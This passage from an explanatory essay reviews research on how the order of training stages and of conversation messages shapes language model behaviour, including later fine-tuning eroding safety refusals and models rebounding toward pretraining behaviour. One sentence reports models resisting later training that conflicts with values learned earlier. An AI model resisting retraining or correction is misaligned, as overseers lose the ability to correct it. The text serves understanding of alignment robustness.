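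The pairs of objectives differ in how much they conflict. HH-RLHF, a dataset from Anthropic, has separate comparisons for harmlessness and helpfulness, mostly on different prompts. PKU-SafeRLHF covers the same two objectives, but many of its harmlessness comparisons pair a refusal with a plainly unsafe answer, which makes the training signal for harmlessness much stronger. Bhandari and colleagues took verbosity and coherence from HelpSteer2. They took instruction following and honesty, which largely reward the same answers, from UltraFeedback.

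They report two measures, both relative to the original model. The *margin* is β times the average change in the log-odds of the preferred answer against the rejected one. With their β of 0.3, a margin of 0.707 means training multiplied those odds by about 10.6 on a typical pair. *Accuracy* is the share of test pairs on which the odds moved toward the preferred answer, and the original model scores 50% by definition.

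These are the margins on HH-RLHF:

| Training | Harmlessness | Helpfulness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Helpfulness only | −0.362 | 0.731 |
| Harmlessness, then helpfulness | 0.707 | 0.283 |
| Harmlessness only | 0.925 | −0.508 |
| Helpfulness, then harmlessness | 0.609 | 0.228 |

The two models trained on both objectives are much closer to each other than either is to the model trained only on its last objective. If only the last objective mattered, the first two rows would match and so would the last two, but neither pair comes close.

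Adding the two single-stage results predicts the final margin fairly well. The sum is 0.563 for harmlessness and 0.223 for helpfulness, and it comes within 30% of the final margin for all four pairs of objectives in both orders. The last section's result for exact optima would suggest roughly this, since multiplying probabilities means adding log-odds. But Bhandari and colleagues' stages were short (281 steps each on HH-RLHF) and probably stopped well before any optimum, so the theory explains the general tendency at most. The recency effect could be much stronger if the original model were the fixed reference.

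The next table compares each objective's final result when it came first with its final result when it came last.

| Dataset | Objective | Margin, trained first | Margin, trained last | Accuracy, first (%) | Accuracy, last (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HH-RLHF | Harmlessness | 0.707 | 0.609 | 61.4 | 59.7 |
| HH-RLHF | Helpfulness | 0.228 | 0.283 | 55.4 | 57.8 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Harmlessness | 16.930 | 13.184 | 95.9 | 95.4 |
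| PKU-SafeRLHF | Helpfulness | 1.230 | 1.575 | 57.4 | 58.7 |
| HelpSteer2 | Verbosity | 3.776 | 3.780 | 80.1 | 83.9 |
| HelpSteer2 | Coherence | 0.720 | 1.023 | 57.0 | 59.8 |
| UltraFeedback | Instruction following | 15.114 | 15.745 | 87.8 | 87.9 |
| UltraFeedback | Honesty | 13.114 | 13.572 | 84.1 | 86.0 |

Six of the eight objectives did better when they were trained last, though often only slightly. The two exceptions were harmlessness on HH-RLHF and harmlessness on PKU-SafeRLHF. On HH-RLHF, the harmlessness margin was 0.707 when it was trained first and 0.609 when it was trained last. Helpfulness did better last, so training harmlessness first was better for both objectives. The same was true on PKU-SafeRLHF, so two principals with these objectives would agree on the order.

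In the HH-RLHF results, the difference comes from how much helpfulness training lowered the harmlessness margin. It lowered the margin by 0.362 when it came first but by only 0.218 when it came second. Harmlessness training raised the margin by about the same amount in both orders (0.925 when it came first, 0.971 when it came last). Putting harmlessness training first therefore made its gain slightly smaller, but it reduced the loss from helpfulness training by more.

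The two orders differ in accuracy by only 1.7 points on harmlessness and 2.4 on helpfulness, and Bhandari and colleagues used one random seed. With 1,000 test pairs, chance alone moves an accuracy near 60% by about 1.5 points. A different shuffle of the training data might therefore reverse the ranking of the two orders. It would hardly make the results fit the pure recency rule, which predicts a harmlessness margin of −0.362, while the experiment found 0.707.

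On HH-RLHF, later training weakened earlier preferences. The helpfulness margin fell by 69% when harmlessness training followed, and the harmlessness margin fell by 24% in the opposite order. On UltraFeedback, however, the instruction-following margin nearly doubled when honesty training followed, and the honesty margin more than doubled in the opposite order.

Averages can also hide losses on individual pairs. When harmlessness training followed helpfulness training on PKU-SafeRLHF, accuracy fell from 67.3% to 57.4%, but the average helpfulness margin rose from 0.622 to 1.230 because large gains on some pairs outweighed losses on many others. The pairs that changed most were often those on which the model already had the strongest preferences. On HH-RLHF, harmlessness training did the most damage to the quarter of helpfulness pairs with the strongest preferences and left the weakest quarter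 almost unchanged. On UltraFeedback, the strongest quarter gained most. General forgetting of earlier training would not produce both results.

None of this tests a direct disagreement like the one over the painkiller question. In HH-RLHF, fewer than 1% of prompts appear under both objectives, and no pair of responses is ranked one way under one objective and the opposite way under the other.

### What near-orthogonal gradients leave unexplained

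Bhandari and colleagues conclude that the losses probably don't come mainly from the two objectives pushing the parameters in opposite directions. During the second stage, they compared the gradient of the current objective with the gradient of the earlier objective on a fixed batch of examples. The cosine of the angle between the gradients would be −1 if a step towards one objective led directly away from the other, and 0 if the gradients were at right angles (*orthogonal*). In the eight runs, the average cosine lay between −0.007 and 0.028. The researchers suggest that the losses may instead come from drift, unequal strength of the two signals or the lack of further practice on the first objective. They call the gradient evidence suggestive rather than causal.

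Near-zero cosines are weak evidence against conflict, however, because almost any two directions are nearly orthogonal when there are enough dimensions. The adapters have about 84 million parameters, so two random directions would typically have a cosine of about 0.0001, and −0.007 is small but well beyond chance. Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, had the same problem when they compared gradients with the direction from a safety-trained model back to its pretrained version. Over all parameters, the cosines were about 0.006 even where the two were significantly related. When they used only the thousand parameters that safety training had changed most within a component, they found cosines of 0.12 to 0.28 in parts of a Qwen model's last layer.

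Small batches make the problem worse. Much of a batch's gradient reflects quirks of its few examples. These largely cancel over hundreds of steps, while a slight but steady pull against the earlier objective accumulates. Comparing one batch with another can therefore understate how far two objectives oppose each other over a whole stage. Comparing two batches from the same objective would be a useful check. If those gradients were also nearly orthogonal, we could learn very little from the result for different objectives.

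Bhandari and colleagues also found that the second stage moved the adapter's weights at right angles to the weights left by the first stage. But some of a LoRA adapter's weights start as random numbers. With the standard starting values and the study's settings, those random weights form a vector with an expected length of about 48.9, and the adapters' lengths after the first stage were between 48.8 and 49.4. The comparison is therefore mostly with the random starting point, and provides little evidence about whether the second stage undid what the first had taught.

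The order of two training stages can matter even when their gradients are orthogonal, because the bracket in the last section depends on curvature. So the study establishes that the effect of order varies with the objectives, but it does not explain why harmlessness held up better than helpfulness.

### How much later stages erase

Researchers call severe forgetting *catastrophic*. In *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025) examined how common it is in practice by comparing almost 30 models with the versions developers had trained them from. They counted the multiple-choice questions that a model answered correctly before a training stage and wrongly after it, and those that changed the other way. They then subtracted the changes that lucky guesses would produce. The ranges below are percentages of all questions in each group.

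| Later stage | Lost | Gained | Lost on safety and truthfulness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Instruction tuning of a pretrained model | 6.7–13.0 | 7.4–11.4 | – |
| Reasoning training of a chat model, little data | 2.6–7.7 | 5.8–9.1 | 2.8–7.5 |
| Reasoning training of a chat model, much data | 1.3–28.8 | 1.4–9.7 | 0.9–19.5 |

When losses and gains are similar in size, an average score can look stable while many individual answers change, which matters to a principal who cares about particular answers. Most training stages caused low or moderate losses, but narrow training could do much more damage. OpenMath 2, a maths model with eight billion parameters, lost the answers to 19.5% of the safety and truthfulness questions and gained the answers to 4.0%. The earlier model had truly known the answers to only about 36%.

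Some of the apparent forgetting was a change in how the models presented their answers. Harmon and colleagues found that code models sometimes put the answer inside a program, or replied with a number when the test asked for a letter. The test also measures only whether a model picks the right option, not whether it refuses a dangerous request.

*CapTrack* (Thede, Winzeck and colleagues, 2026) measured a wider range of behaviour, including how models respond by default. Seven chat models of up to 80 billion parameters were given further training on legal or medical data. Supervised fine-tuning lowered the paper's measures by an average of 12.7% relative to the starting model, against about 2.5% for DPO, although DPO used roughly twice as many examples. This also fits the theory, since only DPO uses a reference model to limit how far training moves the model. The training method used in the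 last stage may therefore matter as much as whose data it uses.

A later stage can restore what an intermediate one removed. After supervised fine-tuning, the Llama models' answers covered 14.1% less of the relevant information than before, but after DPO they covered 4.8% more than at the start. *ACLArena* describes a similar reversal across four training stages on mathematics, web search, online shopping and instruction following. A search score reached 45.2 after the search stage, fell to 14.6 after the shopping stage, then recovered to 33.5 after the instruction stage, which did not train search. The experiment used only this order, so it does not measure how much the order matters.

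Such recoveries make more sense if later training often suppresses a behaviour before it destroys what the behaviour relies on. *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026) tests this with small models that first learn two languages and then train only on English. Performance in the other language falls quickly, but the model's internal representation of it deteriorates only after about a hundred steps. Retraining before then restores the language immediately, while later retraining works much less well. A principal whose preference has vanished from a model's answers might therefore need very little further training to restore it if the later stage was short.

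Forgetting is also fastest at the start of a later stage. In *FOREVER* (2026), a model with 0.6 billion parameters learned a series of tasks, and its loss on earlier tasks rose about seven times faster early in a new task than later on. Doubling the length of the last stage should therefore cause less than twice as much forgetting.

Marek, Cho and Qiu (2026) found in *Forgetting in Language Models* that a low learning rate reduces forgetting but requires many more training steps. If pretraining has nearly filled a model's capacity, the model forgets even at a low learning rate, because it can't learn anything new without overwriting some of what it learned earlier.

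The learning-rate schedule can cancel the advantage of later training examples. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) studies what happens when a single copy of a document enters the pretraining of OLMo 2, an open model, at different times. Copies added at any point in the first 90% of the run were about equally detectable at the end of training, even though the earlier ones had faded more. The earliest copies kept 21% of their peak effect and the latest kept 82%, so the earliest must have had a peak effect about four times as large. The high learning rate early in training gave early examples a larger effect, which here happened to offset their longer exposure to forgetting. Under another schedule, the same documents in the same order could leave unequal traces.

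### Loss of safety behaviour

The effects of safety training often weaken when developers later fine-tune a model on something unrelated. Bach and colleagues trained three chat models on four harmless tasks in turn: general instructions, school mathematics, medical exam questions and reading comprehension. After each task, they sent the model 520 harmful requests and had another model judge whether the replies were unsafe.

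Before this training, Qwen2.5-7B gave unsafe replies to 2.1% of the requests and Llama-3.1-8B to 3.2%. Afterwards, their rates averaged 36.7% and 44.2% over the four checkpoints. A smaller model, Qwen3-4B, averaged 16.6%. The rates varied widely between checkpoints, so the damage did not build up steadily.

The later data contained no requests for harmful answers and nothing to suggest that refusing them was wrong. Whoever wrote the reading-comprehension examples had no stake in how the model handles harmful requests, yet training on those examples could undo the safety team's work. Later training can therefore override earlier training even when the principals have no dispute. In the same way, the pharmacy chain could lose safeguards it wanted to keep.

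How much of its earlier training a model loses depends on which examples come later. In a separate test, Bach and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on only 3,000 of the 15,000 general instructions. Its rate of unsafe replies rose to 18.4% when they chose the examples with the largest gradients, but only to 5.8% when they chose examples with gradients near the median. Both sets were the same size and came at the same point in training. The more damaging examples were mainly tasks with very short answers, averaging 11.5 tokens, and Bach and colleagues attribute their large gradients to a mismatch with the model's longer style of reply. If that is right, a batch of terse packet answers about painkillers might weaken refusals on quite different subjects because of its format.

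The most damaging examples also left the model closer to its pretrained version, so what replaces the safety training may come partly from pretraining rather than from the latest stage.

Bach and colleagues also changed the order of the last three tasks for Llama-3.1-8B. With a random fifth of the examples, switching from one new order to another raised the share of unsafe replies from 7.8% to 15.5%. With a method that restrains changes to important parameters, the same switch lowered it from 15.5% to 12.8%. They give no measure of spread for these runs, so the differences could reflect order, chance or both.

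Preference training can weaken refusals too, though less dramatically. Thede and colleagues found that DPO on legal data reduced refusal of unsafe requests by 7.1% in Llama models and 1.1% in Qwen models. In Gemma models, supervised fine-tuning on the same subject reduced the rate of attempting requests with missing details by 54.9%, and more of those requests ended in refusal. A later stage can therefore unintentionally make a model too permissive or too cautious.

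### Telling early from late

A model may also retain the order in which it learned things. In *Fresh in Memory*, Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025) fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B in six stages. Each stage taught facts about a different group of famous people, whose names they replaced with random strings so that the model couldn't draw on what it already knew. They then asked the model about these people and recorded its *activations*, the numbers it computes internally while processing text.

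When they averaged the activations for each group and projected the averages onto a suitable plane, the six points lay along a line in the order of training. They also trained *probes*, simple classifiers that take activations as input, to distinguish people from the first stage and people from the last. The probes were about 90% accurate on people left out of their training data. Neighbouring stages were harder to tell apart, especially the early ones. After some extra fine-tuning, the model itself could name, with about 80% accuracy, the stage in which it had learned about a person.

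A group's position on the line partly reflects how recently the model was last trained on it. When Krasheninnikov and colleagues trained on one group again as a seventh stage, its point moved to the most recent end. The amount of training also matters, as giving a group 15 passes instead of five moved its point further toward that end.

They then trained the model for 30 more passes over all six groups mixed together. Every group was now equally recent, and nothing in the training rewarded distinguishing them. The probes still told the first group from the last about 63% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. On a second version of the data, with more natural names and questions, accuracy fell from about 80% to 60%. Most of the drop came in the first few passes, after which accuracy stayed roughly level. Krasheninnikov and colleagues point out that recency alone doesn't explain this,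 and they leave a better explanation to future work. Models trained on mixed data from the start showed no such signal, so it comes from the original order.

A model can encode when it learned something without giving later sources more weight. The six groups were about different people and never contradicted one another, so the model never had to favor one source over another. A probe also shows only that the activations contain some information, not that the model uses it to choose an answer. A recency effect can occur even without a record of when the model learned something. The single-parameter model in the last section had nowhere to store such a record, yet it ended exactly where the last principal wanted.

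To connect the two, researchers could teach a model one fact about a person in the first stage of training and a conflicting fact in the last, then see which it gives. If it gives the later one, they could shift its activations along the line that tracks training order and check whether its answer changes.

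## When earlier training limits later training

Later stages weaken much of what the model learned earlier, but they start from the model that the earlier stages produced, so an early principal can keep some influence after its turn is over. Pretraining text might outweigh everything that follows because there is so much of it. An early stage might also leave the model less able to learn from the next one. And if a later stage trains the model on its own answers, the earlier stages largely determine what those answers are.

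### The elasticity theorem

Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) make the best-known argument about data volume in *Language Models Resist Alignment*. They use *elasticity* to mean a model's tendency to return to its pretraining behaviour when fine-tuned further, and offer a theorem to explain it.

The argument treats training as data compression. A program that gives the next token a probability p can store that token in −log₂ p bits, so a model that predicts a dataset well also compresses it well. A model of limited size can't compress everything perfectly, and it saves the most space by fitting the largest dataset best.

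Ji and colleagues consider a model trained on three datasets: pretraining text, a much smaller alignment set, and a still smaller set added later. The pretraining set is k times as large as the alignment set. They assume that the model gives each text its average probability across the three datasets, weighted by their sizes. In their theorem, as the later set grows relative to the alignment set, the model's fit to the first two datasets changes in the same direction, but its fit to the alignment set changes about k times as fast. For Apertus 1.5, k would be roughly 4,000 if its 3.7 million fine-tuning examples averaged 1,000 tokens each. Ji and colleagues compare the pretraining and alignment sets to two springs joined end to end, where the same pull stretches the weaker spring further.

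This theorem does not depend on the order of training, because it concerns how well one model can fit all the data pooled together. If it were right, the people who wrote the pretraining text would have an advantage because they wrote so much, and would have the same advantage if their text came last.

The theorem also depends on strong assumptions. The probabilities of texts in each dataset must follow the same heavy-tailed curve (a Pareto distribution), and a text's probability in one dataset must be independent of its probability in another. Ji and colleagues name the choice of curve as their main theoretical limitation.

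Even under these assumptions, the proof contains an error. Let x₁, x₂ and x₃ be one text's probabilities in the pretraining, alignment and later datasets, scaled so that all three have the same average. The model's fit to dataset i is the average of xᵢ log [(kx₁ + x₂ + lx₃) / (k + 1 + l)]. As l starts to rise from zero, this fit changes at a rate equal to the average of

xᵢ [x₃ / (kx₁ + x₂) − 1 / (k + 1)]

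If we multiply the pretraining rate by k and add the alignment rate, we get the average of x₃ minus the average of (kx₁ + x₂) / (k + 1), and this difference is zero. The fit to the alignment set therefore changes k times as fast as the fit to pretraining, but in the opposite direction. When k is large, the later data dilute a mixture that is mostly pretraining data, which makes the fit to pretraining slightly worse and the fit to alignment slightly better. So the theorem can't explain why alignment is fragile, and the case for elasticity depends on experiments.

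### Resistance and rebound

Ji and colleagues tested two predictions. The first, *resistance*, is that moving a model away from its pretrained state is harder than moving it back. They fine-tuned three Llama models on three datasets and saved a copy after each third of the data. They then trained earlier copies on answers from later copies, and later copies on answers from earlier ones. In all 27 comparisons, the training loss was lower when the model moved back towards its earlier state, though the gap ranged from 0.0002 to 0.096. This is weak evidence, because the earlier copies' answers may have been more predictable, and a model can reach a lower loss on less varied answers.

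The second prediction, *rebound*, is that models with more alignment training revert faster. Ji and colleagues fine-tuned models on 1,000 to 10,000 examples of safe answers or positive film reviews, then on 100 to 2,000 examples of the opposite kind. The models trained on the most positive examples scored highest at first, but their scores fell fastest and ended up lower than the others'. The fall then slowed. Scores fell faster at the start for larger models and for models with more pretraining. The pattern also appeared when DPO replaced SFT in the second stage, and when the negative examples came first.

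Later work has confirmed the rebound but questioned the explanation. In *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, Huang, Chen and Dong (2026) trained models of two to eight billion parameters on safe answers and then on unsafe ones. The models quickly returned to their starting level of safety, no matter how long the first stage had lasted. Models that had learned harmful behaviour also lost most of it after a few training steps on harmless data.

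Huang and colleagues explain this without referring to the size of the pretraining set. Each step of SFT raises the probability of the answers in the data and lowers the probability of the answers the model currently gives. In their simplest case, where answers are one token long and don't affect one another, the second effect adds a term to the change in safety:

−s·C_safe + (1 − s)·C_unsafe

Here s is the probability of a safe answer. C_safe measures how concentrated the safe answers are. It is 1 if the model always uses the same one and 1/n if it uses n different ones equally often. C_unsafe is the same measure for unsafe answers. If a model refuses 90% of the time, the first term is −0.9 when it has one fixed refusal and −0.09 when it has ten equally common ones. The model with one fixed refusal should therefore lose its safety training faster.

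To test this, Huang and colleagues prepared four sets of safe answers, ranging from a single fixed template to answers in many styles. Models trained on the narrower sets lost safety faster, even when compared at the same level of safety. The same happened when the later data were ordinary instructions unrelated to safety. The researchers can't measure the two forces directly in a large model, so they describe these results as consistent with the theory rather than as a direct test. Their formula doesn't obviously explain why more pretraining speeds up the rebound, so volume may still matter.

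An early training stage can leave a trace in a model after its effect on behaviour has gone. Huang and colleagues retrained models on the first stage's data after a second stage had returned them to their original score. Models with a longer first stage relearned faster. In one run with Gemma-2-2B, the model's average log-probability per token on the original safe answers was −1.376 before any safety training. It was −1.152 after 128 steps of safety training had been reversed, and −1.041 after 1,024 steps had been reversed. On average, the model with the longest first stage gave each token about 40% more probability than the original model, although both behaved equally safely. A pull towards pretraining would not explain why the length of the first stage still mattered.

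The safety team in the painkiller example would therefore do little to protect its referral from a later stage by training longer on one stock version. Varying the wording would help more. The trace left by a long first stage would be useful mainly if someone trained on the team's data again, as the language-relearning experiments in the last section also suggest.

### Swapping supervised and reinforcement learning

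Some experiments on mathematics suggest that an early stage can also make a later one less effective. Fu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *SRFT*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with SFT and reinforcement learning in both orders and averaged its accuracy on five mathematics tests:

| Training | Average accuracy (%) |
| --- | --- |
| None | 34.0 |
| SFT only | 47.3 |
| Reinforcement learning only | 49.4 |
| SFT, then reinforcement learning | 52.5 |
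| Reinforcement learning, then SFT | 37.4 |
| Reinforcement learning, then SFT with a KL penalty | 38.3 |

Reinforcement learning followed by SFT scored ten points lower than SFT alone, which scored 47.3%. If the last stage had replaced what came before, the two scores would be about the same, so the earlier stage seems to have interfered with the later one. This reading assumes that the SFT stage was the same length in both cases.

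Fu and colleagues attribute the result to a loss of *plasticity*, the capacity to adapt through further training. Their evidence is the model's *entropy*, which measures how widely it spreads its probabilities. Reinforcement learning left the model close to deterministic. When SFT followed, entropy jumped while accuracy dropped, and entropy then levelled off after about 90 steps. When SFT came first, entropy rose briefly and then kept falling as accuracy improved.

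As the first section described, Acikgoz and colleagues took a model that had reached 38.5% accuracy through reinforcement learning and trained it to imitate a larger model, a method called distillation. Its accuracy fell to 28.4%, close to the 29.2% reached by distillation alone. Distillation appears to have erased the benefit of the reinforcement learning. The model kept getting closer to the larger model even as its accuracy fell, so there was no sign that the reinforcement learning had reduced its capacity to learn.

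With distillation first, reinforcement learning took the models to between 38.5% and 43.1%. With SFT first, it took them to between 33.4% and 36.8%, although the SFT models had started that stage slightly ahead on average. Some models from the two groups also had similar entropy when reinforcement learning began, so entropy alone doesn't show how much a model can still learn. (The comparison of distillation before and after reinforcement learning isn't a pure swap, because Acikgoz and colleagues used one set of problems for the preparatory stages and another for the final ones.)

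The length of an early training stage can matter as much as the type of stage. Stopping distillation after 50 steps, when accuracy peaked, led to the best result, 43.1%. Models distilled for longer had already begun to get worse, and they finished reinforcement learning at 38.5–40.8%.

Developers can easily miss this if they judge each stage by the score at its end. Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues (2025), in *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training*, trained hundreds of models with SFT followed by reinforcement learning. For Llama3-8B, the score after SFT explained only 43% of the variation in the final score. Repeating the same SFT examples for eight passes instead of two raised the score after SFT but lowered the score after reinforcement learning. Training on the shortest examples had a similar effect. With a Qwen3 model, more passes of SFT made the final score steadily worse, even though each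 of those models started reinforcement learning with a much higher score than the base model.

The scores after SFT partly predicted the final scores, with rank correlations between 0.69 and 0.78. Kang and colleagues found that the share of problems a model solves at least once in 64 attempts was a better predictor, with rank correlations between 0.92 and 0.98.

Ding, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Expert Trajectory Utilization in LLM Post-training for Mathematical Reasoning*, reach a compatible conclusion using up to 889,000 SFT examples. They recommend switching to reinforcement learning when the loss on held-out examples has stopped falling or has just begun to rise. They define plasticity differently, as the gap between the score after SFT and the highest score that reinforcement learning could eventually reach. That gap shrinks when a model has less left to learn or has become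 harder to train, so a small gap doesn't necessarily mean that an early stage did damage.

### Training on the model's own answers

The success of Kang and colleagues' predictor fits the first section's reason for putting SFT first, which is that reinforcement learning can't strengthen an attempt that the model never makes. In the usual method for mathematics, the model attempts each problem several times, and training makes answers that score above the average for that problem more likely and the rest less likely. If every answer is wrong, they all get the same score and the model learns nothing from that problem. SFT doesn't have this limit, because someone else supplies the answers.

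*Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) isolates this dependence with a simple task. One operation moves the first digit of a five-digit string to the end, and another adds three to the first digit. Each problem requires a sequence of two to four operations that includes both. Qu taught three small models each operation separately, then gave some copies 100 or 300 examples that combined the two. All the copies then went through the same reinforcement learning. The table shows the percentage of correct answers before and after reinforcement learning.

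| Earlier training | Qwen3-1.7B | Gemma-3-1B | Qwen2.5-1.5B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Separate operations only | 0 → 0 | 0 → 47.6 | 0 → 0 |
| Plus 100 combined examples | 6.4 → 45.2 | 54.8 → 97.9 | 4.6 → 31.1 |
| Plus 300 combined examples | 75.1 → 98.8 | 96.0 → 98.9 | 19.2 → 86.8 |

Before training on the combined examples, all three models could perform each operation almost perfectly but solved none of the 150 test problems in 64 attempts each. Two of them then gained nothing from reinforcement learning, but Gemma improved. Qu found in Gemma's training logs that, before reinforcement learning, it had solved six of 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 attempts. Gemma probably improved because those rare successes gave the training something to reinforce.

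An early principal could limit a later one in the same way. Suppose the safety team's training has cut the probability of the full answer to one in 10,000, and the developer then uses reinforcement learning to reward full answers on the nurse's behalf. A run that samples 8,000 answers has about a 45% chance of producing no full answers. If the safety team had left the probability at one in ten, the same run would produce about 800. SFT, or DPO on a fixed set of pairs, would serve the nurse better because the training data would contain the full answer however rarely the model gave it.

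This also limits the earlier result that preference stages commute at their exact optimum. That result holds only if training accounts for the reward for every possible answer. A real run learns from the answers it samples, and the previous stage strongly influences which answers those are.

### From skills to values

In the experiments on SFT, reinforcement learning and distillation, all the training has the same goal, correct answers, so the results don't show whether a safety team would gain by training a model before or after a pharmacy chain does.

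Training on values should also depend on which answers the model samples, because the training method works the same way whatever the reward measures. But this dependence will often be weaker, because most chat models can already write both a referral and a full answer, whereas Qu's models could not yet combine the two operations. Rewards for values also tend to come in degrees. A judge might prefer a referral that mentions the dose on the packet to one that gives no figure, and training could then move towards the full answer in small steps.

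It is less clear whether loss of plasticity affects how models learn values. In the sequential DPO experiments on HH-RLHF, harmlessness training had almost the same effect after helpfulness training as it did on its own, which suggests that little plasticity was lost over two short stages. Much longer stages, or reinforcement learning that leaves a model nearly deterministic, might reduce plasticity more. Researchers have also observed models resisting later training that conflicts with values they learned earlier.

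Kang and colleagues' warning about scores probably applies to safety training. A safety team that picks the model with the highest refusal rate at the end of its stage could pick one whose refusals disappear fastest in the next. The closest evidence is Huang and colleagues' comparison of narrow and varied safety data, in which equally safe models lost their safe behaviour at different speeds.

### Safety data during pretraining

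If early exposure has a lasting effect on values, pretraining is the natural place to look for it. In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on 600 billion tokens. Some models saw safety material from the start. The others began on text without harmful content and saw the safety material after 20% of the tokens, after 60%, or never. This material consisted of harmful web pages rewritten to explain the dangers, examples of refusals and, in one version, a tag that marked harmful text.

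Sam and colleagues tested the models after pretraining, after instruction tuning that included its own safety examples, and after fine-tuning on school mathematics. With ordinary sampling, the models that first saw the safety material after 20% or 60% of pretraining were generally the safest at the first two tests. After the mathematics training, a start at about 20% worked best, better than the earliest start. The timing of the safety material therefore still affected behaviour after two later stages of training.

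Sam and colleagues suggest that a model may absorb safety lessons more deeply once it has learned the basics of language, though they didn't test this explanation. Early safety material did not appear to impair other learning. Average accuracy on seven standard capability tests was 37.2% for the earliest start, 36.7% and 35.6% for the two later starts, and 36.1% for models that never saw the material.

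The experiment varied order and amount together. Once the safety material was introduced, it stayed until the end of pretraining, so models that started it earlier also saw more of it. The amount alone can't explain the results, because the models that saw the most weren't always the safest. But no model saw the material early and then stopped seeing it, so the experiment can't show how long the effect of early exposure lasts without repetition. To test that, researchers would need to put the same safety tokens near the beginning of one run and near the end of another.

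Sam and colleagues also tested an alternative way of generating text, which considers several continuations at once and discards those that the model is most likely to follow with the tag for harmful content. With this method, models that had seen the tag from the beginning of training did give the safest answers, both before and after the mathematics training. They had probably learned a more reliable link between the tag and harmful text, but a business that uses ordinary sampling would get little benefit from that link.

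## The order of instructions within a conversation

Messages don't change the model's parameters, so a later message can't erase an earlier one the way a later training stage can weaken an earlier one. Every message stays in the *context window*, the stretch of text the model can process at once, until the conversation outgrows it. Order can still matter because the model may use text in some positions better than in others, and developers may train it to treat later messages as replacements for earlier ones.

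### Why a model favours the beginning or the end

A language model represents each token as a list of numbers and passes these lists through a series of layers. In every layer, a mechanism called *attention* mixes a weighted average of other tokens' numbers into each token's own. Most chat models use *causal masking*, which lets a token draw only on itself and the tokens before it. Developers need the mask because the model learns by predicting the next token, which would be trivial if the model had access to later tokens. Each token can therefore influence only itself and the tokens after it, so earlier tokens can influence more of the sequence.

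Suppose a model has two layers and four tokens, and each token attends equally to itself and every token before it. After the first layer, the fourth token is an equal mix of all four. In the second layer, it becomes the average of the four mixes from the first. The first token makes up all of the first mix, half of the second, a third of the third and a quarter of the fourth, so its share of the result is (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4)/4, or 52%. Real layers also carry each token's own numbers forward and add the attention result to them. The second row of the table assumes that these two parts count equally.

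| Share of the fourth token's final numbers (%) | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Attention only | 52 | 27 | 15 | 6 |
| Attention plus the token's own numbers | 26 | 19 | 16 | 39 |

In the second row, both ends count for more than the middle, even though this toy model is untrained. In a real model, training sets the attention weights and can strengthen, flatten or reverse the pattern.

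Attention also needs a way to represent word order, which designers supply through *position encoding*. GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, adds a learned list of numbers for each position. Llama 3 uses rotary encoding, which rotates each token's numbers by an angle proportional to its position, so how well two tokens match depends partly on the distance between them. Both methods let a model learn to favour nearby text.

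Rahimi, Nouri and Yaghoobzadeh (2026), in *Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling*, examined two models with each kind of encoding. They moved a ten-word window through eight texts one word at a time, so that each word occupied every position, and estimated how much each position contributed to the next-word prediction at each layer. If position made no difference, the last two words would account for 20% of the total. They accounted for about 30–40% in early layers, and by the final layer the last word alone accounted for nearly all of the total. The first words had a smaller advantage, which shrank in later layers. Scrambling the words hardly changed these patterns, so they come from the models rather than the texts.

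Recency grows with depth partly because a model with causal masking computes its prediction from the last position. By the final layer, that position must contain all the relevant information, including what it took in from earlier words. The result therefore doesn't show that deep layers ignore the beginning of a text.

### What the training data reward

A model also learns to attend to the positions where useful text usually appears. *Lost in the Middle* (Salvatore, Wang and Zhang, 2025) tested this by training GPT-2 Small, GPT-2 Large and a one-billion-parameter Llama model from scratch on memory tasks borrowed from psychology. Each example was a list of 64 random nouns. In one task, the model had to repeat the whole list in any order. In another, it had to repeat only the last few nouns, with the number varying from one to seven. If each number is equally likely, the model needs the final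 noun every time but the seventh from the end only one time in seven.

The models trained on the second task recalled the latest nouns best, much as the task required. The models trained on the whole list recalled nearly all of it and usually started from the beginning, although nothing in the task favoured early nouns. After training on both tasks together, the GPT-2 models recalled both ends of the list better than the middle. The Llama model still recalled almost everything, but now began its answers from either end.

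To find out why the whole-list task favours the beginning, Salvatore and colleagues gave it to two other kinds of model. A recurrent network, which reads one item at a time and keeps a running summary, also favoured the beginning. T5, which reads the whole list in both directions before it starts to write, recalled all positions about equally well and was about equally likely to start from any of them. This suggests that one-way reading causes the primacy effect, but T5 differs from the other models in other ways too, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reading direction.

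A second experiment points to a mechanism inside the attention layers. Many models develop *attention sinks*, in which the first token receives a large share of the attention even when it carries little meaning. When Salvatore and colleagues disrupted the layers with the strongest sinks, recall in the whole-list task fell most for the first noun and also fell across the rest of the list, while recall in the last-few-nouns task barely changed. Disrupting attention to other positions did only local damage. However, the Llama model showed no significant loss when they repeated the test on a task of filling in missing stretches of a sequence, so the sinks may matter less in larger models.

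Models without attention can also show primacy and recency effects. *Emergence of Primacy and Recency Effect in Mamba* (Airlangga, AlQuabeh et al., 2025) studies a kind of model that, instead of using attention, updates a fixed-size internal state after each token. Each channel of that state keeps some fraction of its contents at every step. A channel that keeps 90% has only 12% of an item left after 20 steps, which favours recent text, while one that keeps 99.9% still has 98%.

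Researchers gave Falcon Mamba 7B lists of up to 128 short statements about who likes whom, then asked it about one statement from the list. Accuracy was highest for statements near the beginning and the end. The researchers then found the channels that held early contents longest and blocked the first statement from entering them. Recall of that statement dropped sharply, but blocking the same number of randomly chosen channels made little difference.

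Airlangga and colleagues also inserted random tokens between the list and the question. Accuracy fell at every position, especially for the most recent statements. Being last on the list had helped only because the question followed straight away. In a conversation, a nurse who gives an instruction and then pastes in a ten-page leaflet might lose much of this advantage.

### When the window fills up

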